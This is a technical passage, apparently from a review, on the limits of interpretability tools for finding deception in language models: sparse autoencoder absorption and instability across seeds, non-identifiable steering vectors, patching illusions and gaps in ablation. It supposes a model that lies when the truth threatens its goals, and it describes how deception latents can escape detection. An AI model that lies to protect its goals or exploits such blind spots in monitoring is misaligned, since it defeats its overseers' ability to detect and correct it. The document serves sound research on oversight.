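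Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

Suppose the inner group contains only the deception latent, and the outer group adds the latents for code and deceptive code. On the activation p + c, the inner group's squared error is 2 if the deception latent does not fire and 1 if it fires at strength 1. Absorption now raises the reconstruction loss by 1 and reduces the penalty by (2 − √2)λ, or about 0.59λ, where λ is the penalty weight. This lowers the total loss only if λ is above about 1.7, whereas in an ordinary SAE any positive λ is enough.

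But the inner group is a very small dictionary. If half of the deceptive activations are p and the other half are p + c, the single direction that reconstructs them best lies about 32 degrees from p, towards c. The inner latent would fire on deception in code, but also on code without deception. This kind of mixing in dictionaries that are too small is known as feature hedging, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite earlier work on it. Nesting can therefore replace some missed cases with false alarms, and someone still has to choose the group sizes.

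### The case for atomic features

Feature splitting and absorption could mean that there are no true units to find. But Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that such units may exist, and that splitting and absorption appear when a dictionary is too small or too sparse.

They start from a strict form of the linear representation hypothesis, in which every activation is an exact sum of at most K directions from a fixed list of M, each with a nonnegative strength. They also assume that no 2K of these directions come close to cancelling out, which excludes ties such as the pyramid example.

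From this they prove that the list is essentially unique if the inputs cover the possible combinations of features and strengths well enough. No other dictionary can reconstruct every activation exactly with fewer than K active latents, and a dictionary with fewer than M latents in total must sometimes use at least 2K active latents to do so. A computer has checked their proofs in the language Lean.

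This is consistent with the blue square example, where, with nine compound latents, only one had to be active instead of two. A single "blue square" direction works if blue and square always occur in the same proportion. But no finite list of compounds will cover every case if the two can occur in any proportion, such as blue with strength 1 and square with strength 3.

Their second main result is about dictionaries that are too small to hold every atomic feature, which is the usual situation in practice. With the right sparsity, such a dictionary recovers the most common atoms first. An atom is certain to be recovered if

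pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

where pᵢ is how often it is active, T(m) is the combined frequency of all atoms beyond the m most common, and C is a constant. The guarantee is weak. If the i-th most common atom has a frequency proportional to 1/i², the number of atoms guaranteed grows only with the square root of dictionary size, so a dictionary 100 times larger guarantees ten times as many. Simulated SAEs did much better than this.

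The theory predicts that many latents in a small dictionary will reappear in every larger one. Peng and colleagues tested this with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. In the dictionaries with 4,096 latents, 72.6 per cent of directions for one model and 69.4 per cent for the other had a match (a cosine of at least 0.7) in all five larger dictionaries. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26 and 59 per cent of their directions. Principal components, which depend heavily on the data, shared at most 15 per cent and usually almost none.

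A more surprising prediction is that a general latent lost to splitting should return if the dictionary keeps growing. The latent for words that begin with "a" did return. With 512 latents in the dictionary, it fired on 96 per cent of the examples beginning with "ab" and 99 per cent of those beginning with "as". With 2,048, it fired on only 24 and 39 per cent, because separate latents had taken over those prefixes. With 131,072, it fired on 95 and 98 per cent, alongside the separate latents. The larger SAEs in this experiment could also use more latents at once, up to 128 instead of 32. When the smaller SAEs could also use up to 128, the dip disappeared, so tight sparsity may have caused most of the splitting.

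That suggests another explanation for the Einstein result. The GPT-2 SAEs that Leask and colleagues trained averaged only 35 to 44 active latents at every size. If that was too few for GPT-2, the theory would predict compounds, and a higher L0 might have separated them. Peng and colleagues similarly think that too strong a sparsity penalty produced Claude 3 Sonnet's cluster of latents for places in San Francisco.

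Peng and colleagues also conclude that scaling up ordinary SAEs may reduce the need for designs with built-in hierarchy. Chanin and colleagues had concluded that changing size or sparsity was unlikely to solve absorption, and had found more of it in larger dictionaries. Much of the disagreement depends on how feature strengths vary. In the absorption proof, both features always have strength 1, while Peng and colleagues allow the specific feature to be stronger than the general one. If "short" has strength 1 and "starts with S" has strength 0.5, a latent that writes both directions equally will add too much S, and no latent can fire negatively to correct it, so absorption makes the reconstruction worse.

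Chanin and colleagues had tried a mild version of this, letting the general feature's strength vary slightly around 1 in artificial data. Absorption became partial, with the general latent firing at 0.22 instead of 1 when both features had full strength, and not at all when the general feature's strength fell to 0.75. Small variations therefore did not prevent absorption, and it is unclear how much the strengths of safety-relevant features vary in a large language model.

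The evidence for atomic features is encouraging, but it comes from embedding models, and Peng and colleagues suggest testing the residual stream next. Nearly a third of the directions in their dictionaries with 4,096 latents did not persist. Even if the theory holds for language models, its guarantee covers only features common in the SAE's training data. If a model rarely deceives anyone, its deception feature could be atomic and still be missing from the dictionary.

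## The same dictionary trained from different random seeds

An SAE starts training from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. Researchers can train it again with a different seed while keeping the model, the data and the dictionary size fixed. If the dictionary were a list of the model's own features, the new run should produce the same list in a different order.

### How many latents recur

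*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares two SAEs trained from different random seeds on the sixth MLP of the language model Pythia-160M. Each SAE had 32,768 latents and was trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Paulo and Belrose matched the latents using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. They ran it once on the encoder vectors and once on the decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

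In the smaller model, only 42 per cent of the latents had a match across the two seeds. For an SAE with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent. Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on the smaller model, and about 35 per cent of the latents in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight. That share fell slowly as they added seeds, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the results better than one that falls to zero.

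Many of the unshared latents had clear meanings. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given only that description could predict fairly well which texts activated it. The latent paired with it in the other SAE was almost perpendicular to it and responded to fragments of longer words. Someone who trained only that other SAE could easily have concluded that the model had no feature for these citations.

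Agreement between seeds fell when the dictionary was larger or more latents could fire at once, and rose with longer training. It was higher for SAEs with ReLU and a sparsity penalty than for TopK SAEs. Earlier researchers had found that over 90 per cent of latents recurred between GPT-2 SAEs trained from different seeds, but they used ReLU and smaller dictionaries. Google DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope, its public collection, started from the same seed, so comparisons within that collection may overstate agreement.

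Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* that the pessimism is excessive. They measured the average cosine between paired decoder directions and got about 0.80 for TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M. This can be consistent with the lower figures, because a high average can include a large minority of poorly matched pairs. If 75 per cent of pairs have a cosine of 0.98 and the rest have 0.25, the average is still about 0.80. Song and colleagues do disagree with Paulo and Belrose about design, as they found TopK SAEs more consistent than ReLU ones. But they chose each SAE's settings to maximise consistency, whereas Paulo and Belrose compared designs at similar sparsity.

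Song and colleagues also showed that runs can disagree with each other even when they closely match the true features. They trained an SAE with 160 latents on 80 artificial features. Its directions matched the true ones with a score of 0.95, but separate runs matched each other at only 0.77, because several latents could represent the same feature and each run learned different ones.

Dictionaries can agree closely when the model is trained on a narrow domain. In *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers*, Varadi, Marosi and Antal (2025) trained a small transformer on molecules written as text strings, then trained ReLU SAEs with 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 latents on each layer. They matched each direction in a smaller dictionary to the closest one in a larger dictionary. In the second of the six layers, the average cosine similarity between matched directions was 0.92 to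 0.94, compared with about 0.16 for random directions. Agreement was lower in the first layer, where the averages were 0.41 to 0.63, and in the last, where they were 0.77 to 0.86. Because they varied the dictionary size, this is not a direct test of seeds.

### Ninety-six dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2

Two runs can show whether a latent recurred once, but not how reliably it recurs. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2. Each had 16,384 latents, of which 64 could fire on a token. All the runs used the same billion tokens in the same order, so they differed only in their initial weights. For each latent i in one SAE, the researchers counted how many of the other 95 contained a decoder direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 to its own:

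p̂ᵢ = (number of SAEs with a match) / 95

On average, a latent had about a 75 per cent chance of reappearing in another run. This is much higher than the 42 per cent that Paulo and Belrose found, but the two studies used different models, locations and dictionary sizes, and Gerasimov and colleagues did not require the encoder vectors to match. They also allowed several latents to match the same partner, but enforcing a one-to-one pairing barely changed the result.

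Few latents were near the average. Gerasimov and colleagues called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95 per cent of runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5 per cent. Their two sets of figures for this configuration put the stable share at 45 and 52 per cent and the unstable share at 8 and 10 per cent.

Unstable latents fired on 0.18 per cent of tokens on average, and stable ones on 0.44 per cent. Automatic descriptions of unstable latents were mostly about spelling, such as words that begin with "Tro", while those of stable latents were more often about phrases or grammar, such as reflexive pronouns. GPT-5 could distinguish the two groups with 88 per cent accuracy using only the descriptions.

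To measure influence, the researchers set randomly chosen latents to zero. They removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, to make up for the difference in activity. Even so, removing the unstable latents barely reduced the explained variance and raised the model's next-token loss only modestly, while removing the stable ones did much more damage.

With longer training, the share of unstable latents levelled off at about 8 per cent after 10 billion tokens. The design of the SAE mattered more. With ReLU and a sparsity penalty, only 0.3 per cent of latents were unstable, but the SAE explained 83 per cent of the variance, compared with 89 per cent for TopK. JumpReLU, which learns a separate firing threshold for each latent, had fewer unstable latents than TopK when both explained 90 per cent of the variance (4 per cent compared with 12 per cent).

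Few teams can train 96 SAEs, or even several. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) predicted from a single run which latents would recur. They used six statistics, such as how often a latent fires, and reached an AUROC of 0.869 on Pythia-70m. The best single predictor was the average cosine between a latent's direction and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Contrary to the researchers' expectation, latents in crowded regions recurred more often. This method could help a team decide how far to trust a latent it has found, but it cannot reveal the latents that training with another seed would have produced.

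### Different directions in the same subspace

When a latent fails to reappear, the new SAE may have missed that part of the activations, or it may have covered the same part with different directions. Suppose SAE A describes a plane with the directions (1,0) and (0,1), while SAE B uses (1,1)/√2 and (1,−1)/√2. Both can rebuild the activation (5,1) exactly:

(5,1) = 5·(1,0) + 1·(0,1)

(5,1) ≈ 4.24·(1,1)/√2 + 2.83·(1,−1)/√2

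Each code has two active latents, so a TopK loss does not favour either. A needs only one latent for the activation (1,0), but the loss would favour A only if the data contained enough such cases. If (1,0) is the model's direction for deception, A has a latent for it. In B, both latents fire at about 0.71 on pure deception and also fire on other things, so neither is likely to be labelled "deception". The choice does not affect the plane as a whole, since the squared strengths add up to 26 in both codes.

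These two pairs would narrowly pass the matching rule, because the cosine of 45 degrees is 0.707. With a third dimension, the match can fail. The directions (−1,2,2)/3, (2,−1,2)/3 and (2,2,−1)/3 are perpendicular to each other and span the same space as the three axes, but none of them has a cosine above 0.67 with any axis.

Gerasimov and colleagues found signs in GPT-2 that unstable latents, which do not recur individually from run to run, still span largely the same subspace. The directions of these latents filled the equivalent of 59 to 65 per cent of the 768 available dimensions, compared with about 80 per cent for an equal number of stable ones. The main directions of the unstable set in one run also described the unstable set in another run almost as well as that set's own main directions did.

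That subspace is large, however, with the equivalent of roughly 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions. A random 450-dimensional subspace would capture 59 per cent of a vector's squared length on average, so only overlap beyond that level is informative. A subspace of this size would also be hard to label or monitor as a unit.

Gerasimov and colleagues used an artificial example to confirm that shared subspaces can cause instability. They built 32-dimensional activations from 100 features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 reliably, but the latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, even though they spanned a similar subspace in each run. Rotation within the plane probably does not fully explain this, because each of 20 latents spread around a plane would nearly always have a counterpart within 45 degrees in another run. Some latents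 had probably picked up directions from outside the plane. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence does not show every unstable latent in a real model arises this way.

The opposite error is to count a latent as recurring only because an unrelated direction happens to be nearby. Lim and colleagues checked for this by comparing when the matched latents fired. The median correlation was 0.90 for the best match and at most 0.03 for the second-best, so most of the matches were real.

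### Rare behaviour and average loss

The results from removing latents suggest that the ones that depend on the seed hardly affect the model's predictions. A developer who wants to reconstruct typical text can therefore reasonably ignore them, but doing so is much less reasonable for someone looking for rare, high-stakes behaviour.

Suppose a latent matters on only one token in a million, and removing it raises the loss on that token by 5. The average loss then rises by 0.000005, which is too little to detect in such an experiment, even if the model's behaviour on that token is very important. This is an inference from how averages work. Gerasimov and colleagues did not test latents for dangerous behaviour, and their results do not suggest that unstable latents drive it. But their unstable latents fired on about one token in 550, and the behaviour that most worries safety researchers is presumably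 much rarer.

Song and colleagues found that latents firing at most 2.4 times per million tokens had an average cosine similarity of 0.51 with their partners in another run, compared with 0.96 for the most frequent latents. The rarest group had only 127 latents and their scores varied widely, so some rare latents do recur. But a survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), also reports that frequent and semantically clear features tend to be stable, while rare or context-specific ones vary.

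A dictionary can also change a lot while its average performance stays good. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) varied the amount of training data instead of the seed. On Gemma 2 2B, SAEs trained on 50 million tokens preserved the model's predictions almost as well as those trained on 500 million. Yet for one TopK-style design, only 29 per cent of latents matched under the strict rule that Paulo and Belrose used.

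### Plausible labels from random networks

A latent can have a clear label even if no other run reproduces it. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested how much evidence such labels provide for a latent. They replaced the weights of Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters with random numbers of the same mean and variance, then trained SAEs on the original and randomised versions. A language model wrote a description of each sampled latent and used it to judge whether highlighted tokens were those on which the latent had fired.

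In many settings, the descriptions scored about as well for random networks as for trained ones, although the gap was wider in the smallest models. The scores fell close to chance in a control where a trained model received fresh noise in place of each word's embedding. This suggests that the descriptions score well on random networks because those networks still pass on information about which word they received, so an SAE can find a latent for that word and a language model can describe it correctly. In random networks, latents activated on only one or a few tokens in every layer, while in trained networks they activated on more varied tokens in later layers.

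A good score therefore confirms that a label describes when a latent fires, but not that the model learned the concept during training or uses it. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites a related finding that baselines made of random features matched trained SAEs on automated interpretability, on detecting concepts with a few latents and on editing the model's behaviour.

Checking whether a latent reappears across seeds is a better test than scoring its description. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2, many descriptions still scored highly, but the share of latents that were stable across seeds fell sharply. A stable latent can still be misleading. For instance, if the training objective encourages absorption, every run may learn a "deception" latent that misses the same cases.

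### Making dictionaries more consistent

Nelson and colleagues tried to make SAEs identifiable with three changes to the TopK design. They let latents take negative values, so that one latent can do the work of two with opposite directions. They also added a penalty that encourages an approximate form of the restricted isometry property, which requires a code z and its reconstruction Dz to have similar lengths:

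(1−δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1+δ)‖z‖²

Here D is the matrix of dictionary directions and δ is a small number. The pyramid dictionary from the introduction violates this condition because subtracting one of its tied codes from the other gives (1,−1,1,−1), which has a squared length of 4 but reconstructs to zero. Checking every combination of latents would take too long, so the penalty applies only to combinations that the encoder comes close to using. The last change was to use an encoder that refines its code over five steps.

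The table shows the effect of adding these changes one at a time. Overlap is the number of latents active in both runs for the same activation, divided by the number active in either run.

| SAE | Overlap, artificial data | Overlap, Pythia-160M | Reconstruction error, Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.113 | 0.398 | 0.166 |
| + negative values | 0.487 | 0.631 | 0.177 |
| + isometry penalty | 0.487 | 0.526 | 0.179 |
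| + five-step encoder | 0.997 | 0.375 | 0.148 |

Each code has 40 active latents, so an overlap of 0.398 means that two runs agreed on about 23 of them, and 0.631 means about 31. On artificial data, the full method made the codes almost identical. On the language model, it reconstructed activations best, but its codes were slightly less consistent than an ordinary TopK SAE's. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the remaining problem is optimisation, because the encoder is expressive enough to reconstruct well.

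*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) replaces the learned encoder with a separate search for the best sparse code for each activation, both during training and afterwards. In four vision and language settings, this improved the consistency of dictionaries by 17.6 per cent and of codes by 35.9 per cent over the average of six SAE designs. In the paper's artificial tests, agreement between runs correlated across methods with recovery of the true features, at 0.90 for dictionaries and 0.99 for codes. This supports using agreement as a stand-in for accuracy, provided that real activations resemble the sparse sums in those tests.

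Another approach is to combine runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the directions from many SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often and trained a new SAE built from them. It reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE. The descriptions of its latents scored slightly higher, but it did slightly worse on two tests that remove a concept by switching latents off. During this brief training, some latents drifted towards directions that reappeared less often, which suggests those directions are useful for reconstruction.

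For an absence claim, keeping only the most reproducible latents could be a mistake, because it discards the ones that few runs find, and rare concepts are likely to be among them. A safety team would do better to search every dictionary. If each run has an independent probability p of learning a latent, the probability that at least one of n runs learns it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a single run has a 5 per cent chance (p = 0.05) of learning a latent for the concept, the chance that at least one run learns it is 37 per cent with nine runs and 90 per cent with 45. More seeds will not help if the concept never occurs in the SAE's training data, and someone still has to recognise the right latent among those in all 45 dictionaries.

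Song and colleagues call on researchers to report consistency scores routinely, ideally broken down by how often latents fire. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends reporting stability across seeds alongside reconstruction loss. For safety claims, the breakdown matters more than the average, because a dictionary can score 0.80 overall but only 0.51 for its rarest latents. A developer who reports that a deception latent stayed silent could also report how many training runs produced a matching latent.

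## Steering vectors and ablation tests

Researchers label a latent using the texts that activate it and find a probe's direction using labelled examples, so both provide evidence of correlation. Interventions could provide stronger evidence, because researchers change the activation and see whether the behaviour changes too. Adding a steering vector tests whether a direction can produce a behaviour, and removing a latent (ablation) tests whether the behaviour depends on it. But a direction can pass either test without representing what researchers think it represents.

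### Different vectors with the same effect

Let o(h) be the scores a model gives to each possible next token when the activation at some layer is h. Adding a small vector v changes them approximately linearly:

o(h + v) ≈ o(h) + Jv

The Jacobian J is the matrix of derivatives of each output with respect to each entry of h. If Jn = 0 for some vector n, then J(v + n) = Jv, so v and v + n have the same effect.

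Suppose J = [1 0], so the single output depends only on the first coordinate. The vectors v = (1,0) and v′ = (1,3) both raise the output by 1, but their cosine similarity is only 1/√10, or about 0.32. The vector (1,−3) also raises the output by 1, and its cosine similarity with v′ is −0.8.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) apply this argument to language models in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. They prove that if J sends any nonzero vector to zero, then infinitely many steering vectors are equivalent under the linear approximation. This condition is hard to meet. J has a row for every token in the vocabulary, usually far more rows than columns, so it may not send any nonzero vector exactly to zero. J also varies between prompts, and n would have to have no effect on any of them. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) checked one layer of GPT-2 Small's residual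 stream in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* and found no direction that left every later component unaffected.

The argument is stronger when researchers measure a single score, such as formality, because a single score has only one gradient. In a model with 4,096-dimensional activations, a small step in any of 4,095 independent directions leaves the score almost unchanged.

Venkatesh and Kurapath ran experiments on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B with five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, they computed v as the average difference in activations over 50 pairs of contrasting prompts. They then added random vectors of length 1, perpendicular to v, and used classifiers to compare the outputs. They measured the difference with Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and treated values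 below 0.2 as negligible. With ten random vectors per trait, d averaged 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen. They also compared v with the first principal component of the activations. Their cosines ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet d never exceeded about 0.25.

These tests are less demanding than they appear. Adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 to a vector v of length 5 gives a vector whose cosine with v is still 0.98. Two vectors can also get similar scores because neither changes the trait much. In a further test with 50 random directions, three of the ten combinations of model and trait averaged above 0.2. In another, d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to noisy classifiers, but noise normally makes d smaller by increasing the standard deviation.

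Venkatesh and Kurapath's most informative test compares the next-token scores directly, using vectors perpendicular to v and of the same length. If these vectors were in the null space, adding them would not change the scores. They changed the scores by 54 to 105 per cent as much as v did. They stress that this change was only 0.47 to 0.73 times as large as the change from replacing v with a random vector. But replacing v removes its effect and also adds the random vector's effect. If the two effects are equally large and perpendicular, Pythagoras' theorem gives a ratio of 1/√2, or about 0.71, even without a null space. The five ratios for Qwen were between 0.67 and 0.73.

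The added vectors therefore changed the model's output, but mostly in ways the trait classifiers did not detect. This supports the conclusion that a behavioural score cannot identify a steering vector, but not the broader conclusion that the vectors are interchangeable.

Venkatesh and Kurapath also estimated the size of the null space from how activations varied over 200 prompts. In Llama's middle layer, they counted only 59 directions with appreciable variation, but with one activation per prompt they could have found at most 199. They acknowledge that they did not check whether the directions with little variation are the ones J sends to zero. Activations can stay constant along a direction on ordinary inputs, yet pushing them along it can still have a large effect.

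### Patching through an inactive pathway

Makelov and colleagues showed how such a direction can mislead researchers who use activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of a model into another. Researchers can also copy only the part along a unit vector v. If h is the activation on the current input and h′ the activation on the other input, the patched activation is

h + (v·h′ − v·h)v

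If the model now answers as if it had received the other input, that does not by itself prove that v carries the difference between the two inputs.

Their counterexample has three hidden units, which hold (x, 0, x) for an input x. The output is twice the second unit plus the third, which equals x. The first unit varies with the input but does not affect the output, while the second could affect the output but is always zero. Suppose the current input is 1 and the patched values come from an input of 5. Patching the third unit gives (1, 0, 5), so the output is 5. Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives (3, 2, 1), so the output is again 5, even though this direction does not involve the third unit. This happens because the patch transfers information about the input from the first unit to the normally inactive second unit.

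To look for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, Makelov and colleagues used sentences like "Mary and John went out, and John gave the milk to", which the model should complete with "Mary". It does this partly by using information about which name came first. Earlier work had traced that information to certain attention heads and found no significant contribution from the MLP in layer 8. Makelov and colleagues searched both that MLP and the residual stream after it for a direction along which patching would make the model choose the wrong name. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which finds such a direction by gradient descent.

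The table gives the average reduction in the gap between the scores for the right and wrong names. A reduction above 100 per cent means that the model scores the wrong name higher on average. The "ignored part" of the MLP direction is the part that the MLP's output matrix sends to zero. For the residual stream, it is the part ignored by the three attention heads mainly responsible for copying the name.

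| What they patched | Reduction in gap | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction without ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream direction without ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Makelov and colleagues found that patching one direction in the MLP had a much larger effect than patching the whole MLP, and that most of this effect depended on a component that cannot reach the output by itself. The residual stream direction kept most of its effect without such a component. They also found an effective MLP direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. They call the result an interpretability illusion.

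Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject that description and regard the findings as facts about distributed representations. They show that removing the part of a direction that does not affect the output can also make a genuine direction look illusory. In the three-unit network, the part of the third unit's direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this shorter vector raises the output only from 1 to 1.8, 20 per cent of the original effect.

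Under the same calculation, (1,1,0)/√2 keeps 40 per cent of its effect, so the supposedly illusory direction scores higher than the genuine one. Rescaling both shortened vectors to length 1 restores the full effect of each patch. Neither version of the test identifies the third unit as the real pathway. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in this network, because rotating the hidden units can swap the two directions' roles. They argue that GPT-2 is different because such a rotation would have to mix activations from separate components, such as the MLP and the residual stream.

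Wu and colleagues also object that a 46.7 per cent reduction in the gap changed only 4.2 per cent of the answers, and they interpret this as a failure to find anything relevant. Makelov and colleagues argue that several components often contribute to one signal, so three contributions of that size would reliably change the answer. They also found illusory directions for factual recall, such as where the Eiffel Tower is. The criticism is stronger here because they fitted and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts.

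The two groups agree on where the information about name order is. When Wu and colleagues ran DAS themselves, patching the residual stream changed about 70 per cent of answers, and patching the MLP changed 4 per cent. The groups disagree about whether an explanation of the model should include a pathway that becomes active only under patching. If a developer makes a model answer honestly by patching a direction, the result shows that the direction can control honesty, but not that the model uses it when nobody intervenes.

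### How fragile SAE steering is

SAE latents give researchers many labelled directions to steer with. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried to repeat Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet demonstrations on Llama 3.1 8B, using public SAEs with about 32,000 latents in each of the model's 32 layers. They reproduced the basic results. A coffee latent in layer 18 responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese, and amplifying it changed the model's answer about its favourite drink from a margarita to coffee.

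Other latents behaved less predictably. One in layer 29 was labeled "references to coffee" but also fired on "coffin", apparently because it detected the letters "coff". When Ronge and colleagues suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". Steering revealed that the label was wrong, but it changed only the word the model used for the same idea. Suppressing a "deception" latent could similarly change how a model words a lie without making it honest.

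The results also depended on the strength and layer of the intervention. Amplifying a tennis latent with a coefficient of 1 changed the model's answer about its favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and it took a coefficient of 2 to produce tennis. Steering in early layers tended to cause chaotic output, while steering in late layers had little effect. Ronge and colleagues chose their examples by hand and studied one small model, so they cannot say how common these failures are. They reasonably argue that a few easily found failures are enough to raise concern about safety-critical uses.

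Larger tests have found related problems. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) measures how well steering works when the context changes. For one common method on Llama 2 7B, the retention score was 0.92 on average but 0.66 in the worst case. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that amplifying a refusal latent made models harder to jailbreak but lowered performance on general benchmarks. Amplifying another latent also lowered performance, so the drop was not specific to refusal. A change in behaviour after steering may therefore have little to do with the latent's label.

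### Whether SAEs steer better than simple baselines

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared SAE steering with simpler methods on two Gemma 2 models. They took 500 concepts from the public labels of SAE latents and tried to make the models include each concept in answers to unrelated instructions. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is 0 if any of them is 0.

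They also measured how well most of the methods detected the concepts in text. The table shows averages over two layers in each model.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent chosen by label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
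| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

SAEs scored well below prompting and fine-tuning, and also below the difference of means, which takes far less compute. The table also shows that a direction's success at detecting a concept was a poor predictor of how well it steered the model's output. Linear probes were among the best detectors but steered worse than SAE latents. Choosing SAE latents with labelled examples greatly improved detection but slightly reduced the steering score.

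Wu and colleagues acknowledged that the SAEs' poor results were at least partly due to poor labels. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) then replaced the automatic labels with tags, such as "baseball", that users had given to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums. They matched latents to tags according to when the latents fired, removed latents that seemed unlikely to affect the output, and kept the 50 best matches. On Gemma 2 9B, latents matched to tags from several forums steered less well than prompting but about as well as the LoRA baseline, which had scored about 0.6 on that model in the AxBench experiments.

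This is good evidence that carefully chosen latents can steer well, but LoRA was not tested under the same conditions. Jørgensen and Hansen took its score from the earlier experiments, which used different concepts. Prompting also improved with the new tags, possibly because they were easier for the model to interpret. Keeping only the best matches also made the task easier than steering towards any concept on a given list. When Jørgensen and Hansen sampled 100 latents at random and used the public labels, the results were largely consistent with AxBench.

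One of their findings supports a closer link between detection and steering. Dropping the filter for effects on the output made only a modest difference, so latents chosen solely by when they fired still steered well. But the method did not work on Llama 3.1 8B with SAEs from Llama Scope, the public collection that Ronge and colleagues also used.

Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as a kind of controlled damage to the model. In one example, they amplified an alcohol latent and asked how to say "good evening" in French. The model answered correctly, then advised the user to drink responsibly. This shows that the latent can make the model bring up alcohol, but not that the model normally relies on it when discussing alcohol.

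### What ablation can show

Ablation tests what a model normally relies on. To ablate latent i, researchers subtract its contribution, fᵢdᵢ, from the activation. If the model stops showing a behaviour, and removing other latents of similar strength does not have the same effect, the latent mattered for that behaviour on the inputs they tested.

Even if ablating a latent stops a behaviour in every test, the model may have other ways to produce that behaviour without the latent. Suppose a model lies if either latent A or latent B is active. A is active when a user asks for a lie, and B is active when the truth would threaten one of the model's goals. If every test prompt asks for a lie and none activates B, ablating A stops every lie in the tests, but the model will still lie in deployment whenever B is active. This limits any safety argument based on ablation, including Anthropic's 2024 sketch.

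Ablation can also make an important latent look irrelevant. If two latents are active and either is enough to produce a lie, removing only one leaves the lie in place. Makelov and colleagues cite earlier work showing that some components of language models are normally inactive but take over when another component is removed. With feature absorption, a general deception latent doesn't fire on cases that a more specific latent has absorbed, so ablating the general latent has no effect on those cases.

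Researchers can test for backup routes by removing several latents together, but the number of combinations grows quickly. With 100 candidate latents, there are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. Researchers can also vary the prompts, which would have revealed latent B. Neither approach is guaranteed to find every route.

Strong negative steering is different from ablation. Ronge and colleagues use a steering coefficient c that changes a latent's contribution from f to (1 + c)f, so a coefficient of −1 removes it. To suppress "coffin", they used −20, which reverses the latent's contribution and makes it 19 times as large. The model's switch to "casket" therefore shows that strong negative steering can suppress the word, but not that the model needs the latent to produce it.

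### What the SAE fails to reconstruct

Even ablating every latent in a dictionary leaves part of the activation unchanged. An SAE's reconstruction x̂ differs from the activation x by an error e, so x = x̂ + e. Jørgensen and Hansen, following Anthropic's method, first compute e, then edit the latents and add e back. Adding e back prevents the SAE's inaccuracy from disturbing the model, but it also means the intervention cannot remove anything in e.

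Suppose an activation contains a deception direction p at strength 1, and the deception latent reconstructs it at 0.8. The remaining 0.2p is in the reconstruction error, so it stays in the activation when researchers ablate the latent. If the dictionary has no latent for deception and the other latents do not reconstruct p, all of p stays.

The error can be large. Claude 3 Sonnet's SAEs could leave 35 per cent of the variance unexplained. Because variance is a squared quantity, the typical length of the error would then be √0.35, or about 59 per cent, of the typical distance between an activation and the average activation. For the GPT-2 SAEs that explained 89 per cent of the variance, the figure is 33 per cent. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) measures the error's length relative to the whole activation, ‖x − x̂‖/‖x‖, and separately measures how much the model's loss rises when x̂ replaces x. The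 two measures can differ because a short error along a direction that later layers use heavily may raise the loss more than a long error elsewhere.

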